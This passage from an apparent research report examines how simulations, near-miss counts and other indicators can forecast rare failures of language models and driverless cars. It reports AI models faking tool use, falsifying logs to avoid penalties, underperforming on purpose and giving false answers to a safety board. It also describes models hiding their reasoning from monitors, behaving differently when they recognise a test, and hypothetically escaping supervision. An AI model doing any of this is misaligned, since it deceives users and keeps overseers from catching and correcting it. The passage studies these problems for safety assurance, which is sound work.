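| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Deployment simulation had the lower loss for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average loss was slightly higher, so the prediction failed (p = 0.66). Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes "no change" a hard forecast to beat. The simulation was closer in eight of the 11 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the nine where it changed less.

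The average depends heavily on a few kinds of misbehaviour. The simulation does much worse than "no change" on fabricated facts and much better on lying about tools, and these two differences almost exactly cancel. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking. An earlier transcription error gave GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the simulation look better than "no change" on average, though not significantly.

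The simulation did better than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, with a lower loss in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). But the researchers corrected this analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat it as confirmation. The estimates from Challenging Prompts were also weak, since each came from a line fitted to just three earlier models.

### The miss on calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. The simulation predicted that this would nearly disappear in GPT-5.4. Instead it became three times as common, and the real rate was 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

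To find the source of such errors, they also ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This splits each error into two factors:

$$\frac{\text{forecast}}{\text{real rate}}=\frac{\text{simulated rate, old conversations}}{\text{simulated rate, new conversations}}\times\frac{\text{simulated rate, new conversations}}{\text{real rate}}$$

The first fraction measures the effect of using conversations with GPT-5.2 instead of those people later had with GPT-5.4. The second measures how far the simulated environment differs from the real one. The two errors can cancel. If one doubles the forecast and the other halves it, the forecast is correct despite both errors.

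Differences between the test environment and real use caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from what runs ChatGPT, which they have since fixed. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search repeated weeks later may return different pages.

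Recent conversations might give better forecasts, because the rates often varied more during one model's deployment than between neighbouring models. However, OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during deployment, so changes in users' requests may not explain all of this variation.

The simulation regenerates only one reply per conversation, so it can't show how users would respond to the new model. Engineers would face a similar limit if they replayed recorded drives through a new pedestrian detector. Once the new detector would have made the car brake earlier, the recording no longer matches what the camera would have seen. In preliminary experiments with ChatGPT, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

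The method did better at discovering calculator hacking than at predicting its rate. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a retrospective run of the automated audit showed that it would have found the behaviour before release. An audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers assume that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times in 700,000 conversations, so it would catch new behaviour more common than about 3 in 100,000. One retrospective success is limited support for that assumption.

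### Shared graders and missing conversations

The same grader produced the forecasts and the rates measured in use, so the two can agree even when both are wrong. If GPT-5.4 gives 40 harmful replies per 100,000 and the grader catches half, both figures might be 20 and the forecast would look perfect. Even one false alarm per 50,000 harmless replies adds two per 100,000 to both figures, about half the measured rate for extremism or self-harm. A consistent grader can still reveal a change between models, but an acceptance criterion for harmful replies requires separate evidence that the grader is accurate.

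OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier safety reports, but its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the grader for fabricated facts as less precise. To detect deception, the graders also read the model's reasoning, so they may miss deception when the model doesn't reveal its intentions in that reasoning.

Williams and colleagues used only conversations from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, employees' conversations, and traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex (OpenAI's coding agent) and the API through which other companies use the models. Someone planning a crime might well prefer a temporary chat, so failure rates in temporary chats could be quite different. The study left the excluded traffic out of both its forecasts and its measured outcomes, so the match between them is no evidence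 about that traffic.

A flagged reply also is not necessarily a safety failure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), such forecasts cover the model alone, and the safeguards around it should reduce the real rate of violations.

### What public conversations can predict

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had three of the models write new replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts based on these replies were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 64% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

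Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five models and found a correlation of 0.65 between WildChat rates and real rates. Like the 0.91, this figure is higher because some kinds of misbehaviour are more common than others. To avoid this problem, they also ranked the models separately for each kind of misbehaviour, and found an average rank correlation of 0.57 with the real order. Conversations two to three years old therefore gave a useful signal, though one in 20 forecasts was wrong by a factor of more than 11. Errors were much larger for misbehaviour connected with tools and long tasks, which are scarce in WildChat.

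The average forecasting error for deception and similar misbehaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0 when the grader could not see the models' private reasoning, which an outside auditor would usually not see either. The error increased most for forecasts of how often models conceal uncertainty.

Sheahan and Carroll also tested 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts. Eleven of these models had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, and the two tests ranked them in almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.97). But they had no real failure rates for other companies' models to compare with either ranking. They suggest that both tests may measure the models' general quality. The judge was also an OpenAI model, so it might have rated OpenAI's models more favourably.

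### Later releases and coding agents

OpenAI still publishes forecasts, but changes to its method have made them hard to check. In April 2026 it forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would count as harassment, and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in its estimates. By July it had changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with real rates. Its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the next models, was 8.6 per 100,000. But it found no significant difference in harassment between the two models in the new simulation, so most of the drop probably comes from the change in measurement.

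The July forecasts compare one simulation with another instead of with real rates. If the simulated rate is half the true rate for both models, the ratio between the two simulated rates is still correct. This helps predict changes, but doesn't help show that a rate is below an acceptance criterion.

Coding agents are harder to simulate because they edit files and use live systems, where an unreleased model could do real damage. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate these systems' responses. At first, a judge asked to pick the real continuation from a pair chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the imitating model was given the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections.

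The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI reports that it found an increase of similar size when it monitored its employees' real use. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work for agents, though it covers only one release and one company's staff.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the next model, Astra, with Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks as well as on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour:

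| Test | Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a planted, forbidden target during very hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Trying to get around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Unintended outcomes in office software, with default instructions | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Serious unwanted actions in simulated coding work | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra did better than Sol on all four, but by very different amounts. Astra still had 34 cases of serious misbehaviour in the simulation, compared with 73 for Sol, although a developer who relied on the hacking test might have expected none. The 95% interval for this 53% reduction is about 30% to 69% if the cases are independent.

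The coding simulation also seems less lifelike than the one for chat. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated chats and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional evaluations. In the coding simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Leaving out the tasks where either model expressed such awareness hardly changed the result (57% fewer serious actions), but this check misses any awareness they didn't express.

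## Can frequent minor events stand in for rare serious ones?

Drivers have far more near misses than crashes. If both have the same causes, engineers can count near misses for a few weeks and estimate a crash rate that would take years to measure directly. Counting minor events in this way could let developers of driverless cars and language models avoid the very large number of trials that the zero-failure bound requires.

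Traffic engineers have used near misses in place of crashes for decades. In the 1980s, the US Federal Highway Administration published guidelines for observers who recorded near misses by hand, according to *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026). The paper cites two conditions for this substitution. Near misses and crashes must have similar causes, and their frequencies must be strongly correlated. Most studies check the correlation, because comparing causes takes detailed crash investigations.

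### From near misses to crashes

A common measure of a near miss is time to collision, the time until two road users would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

$$TTC=\frac{\text{distance between them}}{\text{speed at which that distance is shrinking}}$$

A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian 20 metres ahead has a time to collision of 1.4 seconds. The car hits the pedestrian if that time reaches zero.

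Older methods assumed a fixed number of crashes per near miss. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, needs neither that ratio nor any crash records, as *Road safety of passing maneuvers* (2018) points out. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) uses the version known as peak over threshold:

1. Engineers record the shortest time to collision in each encounter and put a minus sign in front of it, so that the most dangerous encounters have the highest values.
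2. They keep the encounters beyond a threshold, for example those with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.
3. They fit a curve, the generalised Pareto distribution, to how far these encounters go past the threshold.
4. They extend the curve to zero seconds and read off the probability of a crash.

Another version, block maxima, uses only the most dangerous encounter in each block of observations, such as an hour. With a threshold of *u* seconds, the curve in step 3 gives

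$$P(\text{crash}\mid\text{near miss})=\left(1+\frac{\xi u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here σ is the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is zero, the formula becomes e^(−u/σ). The result is very sensitive to ξ. Suppose a junction has 400 near misses a year, *u* is 1.5 seconds and σ is 0.3:

| ξ | Near misses per crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 148 | 2.7 |
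| 0.1 | 58 | 6.9 |

If ξ were −0.2, the formula would give a crash probability of zero. With 400 near misses, chance makes ξ uncertain by about 0.1 in either direction. However, a new fit would also change σ, which would offset part of the difference.

Comparisons of extreme value estimates with recorded crashes have had mixed results. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes two early comparisons. Songchitruksa and Tarko used video of near misses to estimate crashes over several years, with promising results. Zheng and colleagues found fairly large errors for lane-change crashes on freeways, though peak over threshold did better than block maxima. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* cites evidence that extreme value methods predict crash frequency better than regression does. That is a reason to prefer them, but anyone using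 them in an assurance case would still need to show that the remaining error is small enough for the case's acceptance criterion.

The extrapolation also assumes that nothing changes abruptly between a near miss and a crash. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (2024) makes a similar assumption when it places conflicts and collisions on one spectrum. This assumption might fail, for example, if most near misses at a junction involve drivers who brake late while most serious crashes involve drivers who never look up from their phones, because the curve would then mainly describe late braking.

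### Hard braking

Li and colleagues compared hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Hard braking occurred on 18 times as many road segments as crashes did. After adjusting for road type, ramps, lanes and curves, they found that segments with more hard braking had significantly more crashes in both states.

The link between hard braking and crashes was much stronger in Virginia, with a coefficient of 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses natural logarithms, road segments with twice as much hard braking had about 17% more crashes in Virginia but only 1.4% more in California. The California data cover about 100,000 segments, enough to make even a very weak link statistically significant.

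On one California freeway segment, hard braking and crashes share a cause. Vehicles joining from another freeway have to cross the path of vehicles leaving for it within about 100 metres, and merging at speed leads to both sudden braking and collisions. The segment had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and its rate of hard braking was over 70 times the average for the state's freeways. Yet with a coefficient of 0.02, 70 times as much hard braking predicts only about 9% more crashes, while the presence of a ramp multiplies the predicted crash rate by about 3.5. A map of ramps would therefore have been more useful for predicting crashes here than the braking data.

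The braking data come from recent months and the crash data from the past ten years, so the comparison can reveal only the effects of fairly stable conditions such as road layout. It also compares places, so it doesn't show that software updates that reduce hard braking also reduce crashes. The same problem arises with surrogate endpoints in medicine.

### Disengagements

A disengagement occurs when an automated car hands control to its test driver or the driver takes it. For years, companies testing in California had to report disengagements, and many people treated a low rate as a sign of safety. *Mixed-Effects Model to Assess the Effect of Disengagements on Speed* cites an analysis of 159,840 disengagements and 124 crashes, or about 1,300 disengagements per crash.

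Disengagements that accompany crashes seem to have different causes from disengagements in general. The same paper cites a review of manufacturers' reports in which software problems were the most common cause of disengagements. But *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), which examined 41 disengagements that accompanied crashes, attributes none of them to a fault in the vehicle's system. Operators had taken over as a precaution in 19 cases, and 16 were reactions to a reckless road user nearby.

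This doesn't show that software faults are harmless, because test drivers may have intervened before those faults could cause a crash. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) reports simulations by Google and Waymo suggesting that about one in five manual disengagements would have ended in a collision if the driver had not intervened.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also points out that disengagements may become rarer because test drivers come to trust the car, even if the system hasn't changed. There would then be fewer minor events, but the risk from the software would be the same. The risk could even rise if drivers became too slow to intervene. The paper doesn't measure whether this happens, but a company's disengagement rate alone can't rule it out.

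California updated its autonomous vehicle rules on April 28, 2026 (for background, see California State Assembly, *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, 2026). In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, the Department of Motor Vehicles supports replacing disengagement reports because companies were reporting too many routine events unrelated to safety. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists the new measures, which include system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking.

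### Forecasting the worst query

For language models, the counterpart to time to collision is the probability that a query produces a given behaviour, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the query's elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A harmful request that a model complies with once in 10,000 tries, on average, is a near miss, but a test that samples a single answer will almost certainly record a refusal.

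The method uses the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample to forecast those in a much larger one. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. For large *n*, Jones and colleagues assume that

$$-\log Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-k}$$

and fit the constants C and *k* to the ten queries with the highest probabilities. In this invented example, each tenfold increase in *n* reduces −log Q(n) by a third:

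| One query in | Exceeds an elicitation probability of | |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. The remaining 28% must therefore have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

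Most of these forecasts concern the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other ways of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers and searched them for a keyword that indicated harmful instructions. These forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether any query's elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

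A model can be risky even if each query is very unlikely to elicit a harmful answer. If each of 90,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 59%.

### Queries missing from the sample

Jones and colleagues drew the small and large samples from the same source, but the small sample can still miss a rare kind of query. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, describe a model that complies with a dangerous request for one prompt in 100 million. A test with a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about a hundred. If the model's behaviour on common prompts carries little information about its behaviour on rare ones, forecasts based on the common prompts can't be reliable.

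Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real prompts from WildChat that were marked as toxic. They tried to predict replies that begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the worst case was too low for all eleven models.

Another proposal is to train a model so that its highest risks follow the forecast line more closely. In a game where the model has to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made leaks much less likely. But without a safeguard against raising the risk, the forecast improved while the highest probability of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

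### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling doesn't extrapolate from minor events. Researchers alter the model so that it produces the serious failure often, then correct for the alteration:

$$\hat P=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here *p* and *q* are the probabilities that the original and altered models give answer $x_i$, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the ratio p/q for those answers averages 1 in 2,000. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 1 in 10,000. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would probably contain no harmful ones.

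In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance of harmful answers by changing models' internal activations. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also showed that testing a request once can miss harmful answers. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when each was tried once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was tried 10,000 times. For another model, Phi-4, rewording a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

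Angell and colleagues used such estimates to forecast the worst case among new queries, with good results. Their test was easier than the one by Jones and colleagues, because they randomly divided rewordings of the same 309 requests between the sample used to make the forecast and the sample used to check it, and the second was only about 2.3 times as large as the first.

For much rarer outputs, researchers have mostly worked with small models, where they can check their estimates. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ran models with one, two or four layers on 4.3 billion random inputs per type of text to measure how often each model chose a particular next word or word fragment. They then tried to estimate these probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, using only 65,536 runs.

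Importance sampling, here a search for inputs that produce the rare output, worked best. Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolating from activations. One method splits each of the model's final activations into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method outperformed ordinary sampling but treats the two parts as independent when they are only uncorrelated. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the resulting distortion mostly causes the method to overestimate the probability of rare events.

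Newer methods work on larger models. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) retrains a copy of the model to produce the event, and tests this on models with up to about 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for events this rare averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and makes extra copies of half-finished answers that seem to be heading towards the event.

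These estimates require a clear definition of the failure and a reliable way to recognise it. With a limited sample, importance sampling will also usually give too low a figure, sometimes by a lot, if the altered model rarely fails in one of the main ways the original model does. The newer methods estimate the risk for a given prompt, so estimating a failure rate in use still requires the operational profile.

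### When the causes differ

Suppose a driverless car brakes hard 1,000 times per million miles, for two reasons:

| Cause | Events | Share that end in a crash | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector mistakes a shadow for a person | 990 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 |
| The detector finds a real person too late | 10 | 1 in 10 | 1.0 |

An update that removes 90% of the false alarms reduces hard braking by 89% but crashes by only about 8%. The count of hard-braking events mostly measures false alarms, which rarely hurt anyone.

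Engineers can reduce this problem by weighting each event by its chance of becoming an accident. *The fair reward problem* (2019) describes this approach for nuclear power, where there have been few accidents but hundreds of significant precursors. In the example, late detections make up 1% of the events but 91% of the weighted total. The simulations of disengagements apply the same idea to driving. Engineers still have to estimate the weights, and a simulator may make an event look harmless when it would be dangerous on the road.

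Weighting can't help if the serious failure has no minor version. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* considers AI systems that intend to escape human supervision and misbehave only in the rare cases where nobody will catch them. A developer could train such a system out of every mild violation seen in testing without making serious ones less likely.

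## How can a real correlation mislead?

Suppose a team has reliable data showing that detectors with higher robustness scores miss fewer pedestrians. The correlation describes the detectors the team tested, under the conditions of those tests. The team will want to apply it to a new detector, an update or another city, and it can fail there even though the original study was sound.

### Confounding

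Software engineers ran into this problem in the 1990s. Object-oriented programs consist of units called classes, and several studies had found that classes with a more complicated structure contained more faults. The link was plausible, since people make more mistakes in code that is hard to understand. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999; later published as a journal article by El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 2001) tested whether class size could explain it instead.

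They used 174 classes from a telecommunications framework. Failures in the field had revealed 192 faults, spread over 70 of the classes. The odds ratios below show how many times higher the odds of a fault are when a metric rises by one standard deviation, so 1 means no link:

| What the metric counts | Rank correlation with size | Odds ratio, ignoring size | Odds ratio, adjusted for size |
|---|---|---|---|
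| Methods, weighted by complexity | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| Other classes it is connected to | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| Methods it can trigger | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added to those it inherits | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |

All four links were statistically significant before the adjustment and none was afterwards. Longer classes have more of everything, including faults.

An invented example in the same study shows how strong a misleading correlation can be. In it, 91% of large classes and 9% of small ones are faulty, regardless of whether they have many or few connections to other classes. But nine in ten large classes have many connections and nine in ten small ones have few, so in the pooled data 83% of highly connected classes are faulty, compared with 17% of the others.

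The real data don't prove that structure is irrelevant. When a metric has a correlation of 0.88 with size, few classes are complicated but short, so 174 classes may be too few to reveal a modest effect of complexity alone. El Emam and colleagues also reanalysed data on 32 classes from another system and found that several design metrics were still linked to faults after adjusting for size. But the problem was not limited to one program. Tahir and Xiao (2021) cite a 2014 study by Zhou and others that also found a confounding effect of size for most metrics.

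Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size…"*, objected that size isn't a confounder. A confounder has to come before the indicator in the causal chain, but engineers can measure many of these metrics before they can measure size. If a complicated design leads to long code and long code leads to faults, adjusting for size removes a real effect of the design. Correlations alone can't show which account is right. Engineers need to know how the program was developed, or deliberately change the design and see whether the faults change.

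For language models, general capability can play the role of class size, as the analysis in *Safetywashing* suggests. The usual check is a partial correlation, which estimates the link between an indicator X and safety Y among models with the same capability Z:

$$r_{XY\cdot Z}=\frac{r_{XY}-r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2)(1-r_{YZ}^2)}}$$

Suppose capability correlates at 0.8 with the indicator and at 0.7 with safety, and nothing else connects the indicator to safety. The two will then have a correlation of 0.56, and adjusting for capability correctly reduces it to zero. But if the capability score has a reliability of only 0.7, the adjusted correlation is 0.28, which a team could easily mistake for a genuine link. The adjustment also doesn't correct for unmeasured confounders.

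### Pooling different conditions

Two detectors, P and Q, go through separate test programmes. P's tests take place mostly by day and Q's mostly by night:

| | Missed by day | Missed by night | Share of tests by day | Missed overall | Missed if 80% of use is by day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1% | 20% | 90% | 2.9% | 4.8% |
| Q | 0.5% | 15% | 10% | 13.55% | 3.4% |

Q has a lower miss rate than P in both conditions, yet its overall miss rate is more than four times as high. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. If P also has the higher robustness score, the pooled results will look like evidence that robustness reduces misses, even though the more robust detector has the higher miss rate in each condition.

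The team can detect the reversal by comparing the detectors separately by day and by night. It should then weight both sets of results by the same operational profile, as in the last column. This works only for recorded conditions. If Q's night tests also took place in heavier rain, even the night comparison is unfair to Q.

Splitting the data further doesn't always help, because some groupings depend on the detector itself. For example, a comparison might include only encounters in which the car was already within 20 metres of the pedestrian when it first had a chance to react to a detection. A better detector will have found most of the easy-to-detect pedestrians earlier, so its remaining encounters are the hard ones and it may appear to miss more people.

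### From whole models to single inputs

Two measures can agree on average and still disagree about individual inputs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared two signs that a model recognises a test: a probe of its activations, and a second language model's score for how clearly the reply showed that awareness.

All six open models in the study had a layer whose activations separated test prompts from ordinary conversations, and all six models' replies occasionally showed awareness of being tested. In the two models followed through training, both signs became stronger after developers fine-tuned the base model on examples. But across individual prompts, the rank correlation between the two measures was below 0.19 in every model. In four of the six, the activation probe predicted awareness in the replies no better than a random direction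 did.

The ceiling on the correlation is low partly because few replies scored above zero. Even in the model with the most such replies, only 6.1% did, so a perfect indicator could reach a rank correlation of only about 0.41. The comparison with a random direction is therefore better evidence than the coefficient. A developer who wants to flag individual replies needs to test the indicator on individual replies, separately for each model.

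### Too little variation

Links also look weaker among similar models. Suppose an indicator has a correlation *r* with safety among models of all kinds, and a developer looks only at a group whose indicator values vary *u* times as much. If the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the correlation in the group is

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}$$

With *r* at 0.9 and *u* at 0.3, the correlation falls to 0.53. The indicator would put about 86% of pairs of models in the right order in the full set, but about 68% in the narrower group.

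A study of similar models may wrongly dismiss a useful indicator, while a study that mixes weak and strong models may recommend one that ranks similar models badly. For example, accuracy on familiar data ranked the vision transformers badly on most shifts. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that the behaviour of the safest leading models often varies too little between test conditions to measure, and that their very low rates of bad behaviour could be due to the models recognising the test.

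Researchers can report the spread of the indicator along with the correlation, and invert the formula to estimate the correlation in a wider group. But that estimate assumes the linear relationship also holds for models they haven't tested. Harder tests may restore some variation, but researchers then have to show that failures on those tests correlate with failures in ordinary use.

### Searching for an indicator

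A team that tries 20 useless indicators on 13 models has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" correlation. Dividing the 5% significance level by 20 corrects for this, but raises the correlation required for significance from about 0.55 to about 0.76. An indicator with a true correlation of 0.5 would then pass only about 8% of the time, when its measured correlation happened to be far above the true one.

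Automated searches can also select variables that are pure noise. El Emam and colleagues cite a simulation of a procedure that adds variables to a model one at a time. When the candidate variables were correlated with each other, the proportion of noise variables selected reached 74%.

New data are a better remedy than a stricter threshold. *The prompt is the tell, not the reasoning trace* describes an apparent 22-point effect in a Qwen3 model, attributed at first to the model's remarks about being in a test. The effect disappeared in a separate sample with a preregistered plan. People's labels of which prompts were evaluations predicted refusals, and this pattern held up better across six models, though it might still come from other differences between the two kinds of prompt.

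### Changed settings

A link can break even when the model and the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested this with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. The developer uses labelled questions to find a threshold, say 15%, such that the model gives the correct answer at least that much probability on at least 90% of the questions. In use, the system returns every answer with a probability of at least 15%, and the set should contain the correct one about 90% of the time.

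Which answers pass the threshold depends on settings that operators often change. One is temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its probability over the answers. Suppose a model gives three answers 50%, 30% and 20% at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 66%, 24% and 11%. The third answer now falls below the threshold and drops out of the set, although the model itself has not changed.

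Doula and Mühlhäuser tried 12 combinations of temperature and number format on eight small language models. Here is how often the sets contained the correct answer when the models ran in a compressed 4-bit format at a temperature of 0.5:

| Dataset | Calibrated under the same settings | Under other settings, average | Under other settings, worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 0.902 | 0.639 | 0.508 |
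| Common-sense questions | 0.912 | 0.827 | 0.789 |
| Topic classification | 0.901 | 0.863 | 0.827 |

The fall to 0.64 occurred on one dataset at a low temperature. When the researchers averaged over all four temperatures in use, coverage on the exam questions fell only to 0.842. They found no simple rule for predicting which changes reduce coverage the most, and in some cases coverage rose.

A developer can detect the problem by recalibrating under the exact settings of the released system. If those settings may vary, the developer can calibrate under each combination and use the most cautious threshold. This restored the 90% target in nearly all cases, but it made the sets larger and thus less informative, and it covers only the settings the developer thought to include. Similarly, engineers who compress a pedestrian detector to fit a cheaper chip need to check again how its confidence relates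 to missed pedestrians.

### Choosing the best score

Developers often test many versions of a system and release the one with the best score. Assume that the indicator and safety both follow a normal distribution, with a correlation of 0.9, and measure each in standard deviations from the average. The expected safety of a system with indicator value *x* is then

$$E[\text{safety}\mid \text{indicator}=x]=0.9\,x$$

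A system chosen for scoring 3 standard deviations above average on the indicator should be about 2.7 above average on safety, because part of its high score is probably luck or some quality unrelated to safety. Individual systems will vary around this value with a standard deviation of about 0.44, so the 95% range is roughly 1.8 to 3.6.

This seemingly small shortfall matters for a failure rate. If each standard deviation of safety halves the rate, a developer who takes the score of 3 at face value will expect 12.5% of the average rate. The expected rate is about 16%, which means nearly 30% more failures. The chosen system is still the best choice, and the developer can correct the forecast by multiplying the score by the correlation. This correction needs a good estimate of the correlation, and it assumes that the relationship stays linear at extreme scores, where there are few systems to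 check it.

### Training on the indicator

Training on an indicator of safety, unlike using it to choose among existing systems, can change how the indicator relates to safety. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, including changes that have nothing to do with safety. This is a form of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

Imagine a chatbot that deceives users in 2% of conversations and reveals 80% of those deceptions in its written reasoning. A monitor that reads the reasoning flags 1.6% of conversations. The developer then penalises flagged reasoning until the monitor flags only 0.1%. If the chatbot still reveals 80% of its deceptions, deception has fallen to about 0.13% of conversations. But the monitor would also flag 0.1% if the chatbot still deceived users in 2% of conversations and revealed only one deception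 in 20.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes a real case with a similar ambiguity. In one test, a model could falsify logs to avoid penalties. A version of o3 from before safety training reasoned about graders or oversight in 54.9% of runs and took the forbidden action in 95.2%. For the released model, these figures were 2.7% and 0.7%. The researchers say they can't yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

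Another test gave models a reason to underperform deliberately. Between the same two versions, reasoning about oversight rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. A third test checked whether a model would give a safety board a false copy of its earlier survey answers. Over an earlier stretch of training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, with no significant net change in misbehaviour. A developer therefore can't assume that less of this reasoning means a safer model. OpenAI warns that training against a model's written reasoning, or against probes of its activations, may make the model better at avoiding detection.

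Developers can check whether the correlation still holds by comparing the indicator used in training with one that played no part in it. If the model rarely reasons about deception anymore but independent checks of its actions find as much deception as before, its reasoning is no longer a useful indicator. Agreement between the two indicators is reassuring only if they don't both miss the same failures.

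### When a model recognises the test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, its test results may not predict its behavior in use, even if the model itself doesn't change. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured this by altering activations to make open models more or less aware of a test. Reducing awareness raised the share of harmful tasks that Qwen3 carried out in realistic scenarios from 20.1% to 41.8%, but lowered QwQ's share from 36.2% to 28.8%. Increasing QwQ's awareness raised its share to 56.3%. A model may comply more readily if it thinks a scenario has no real consequences, so awareness can make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

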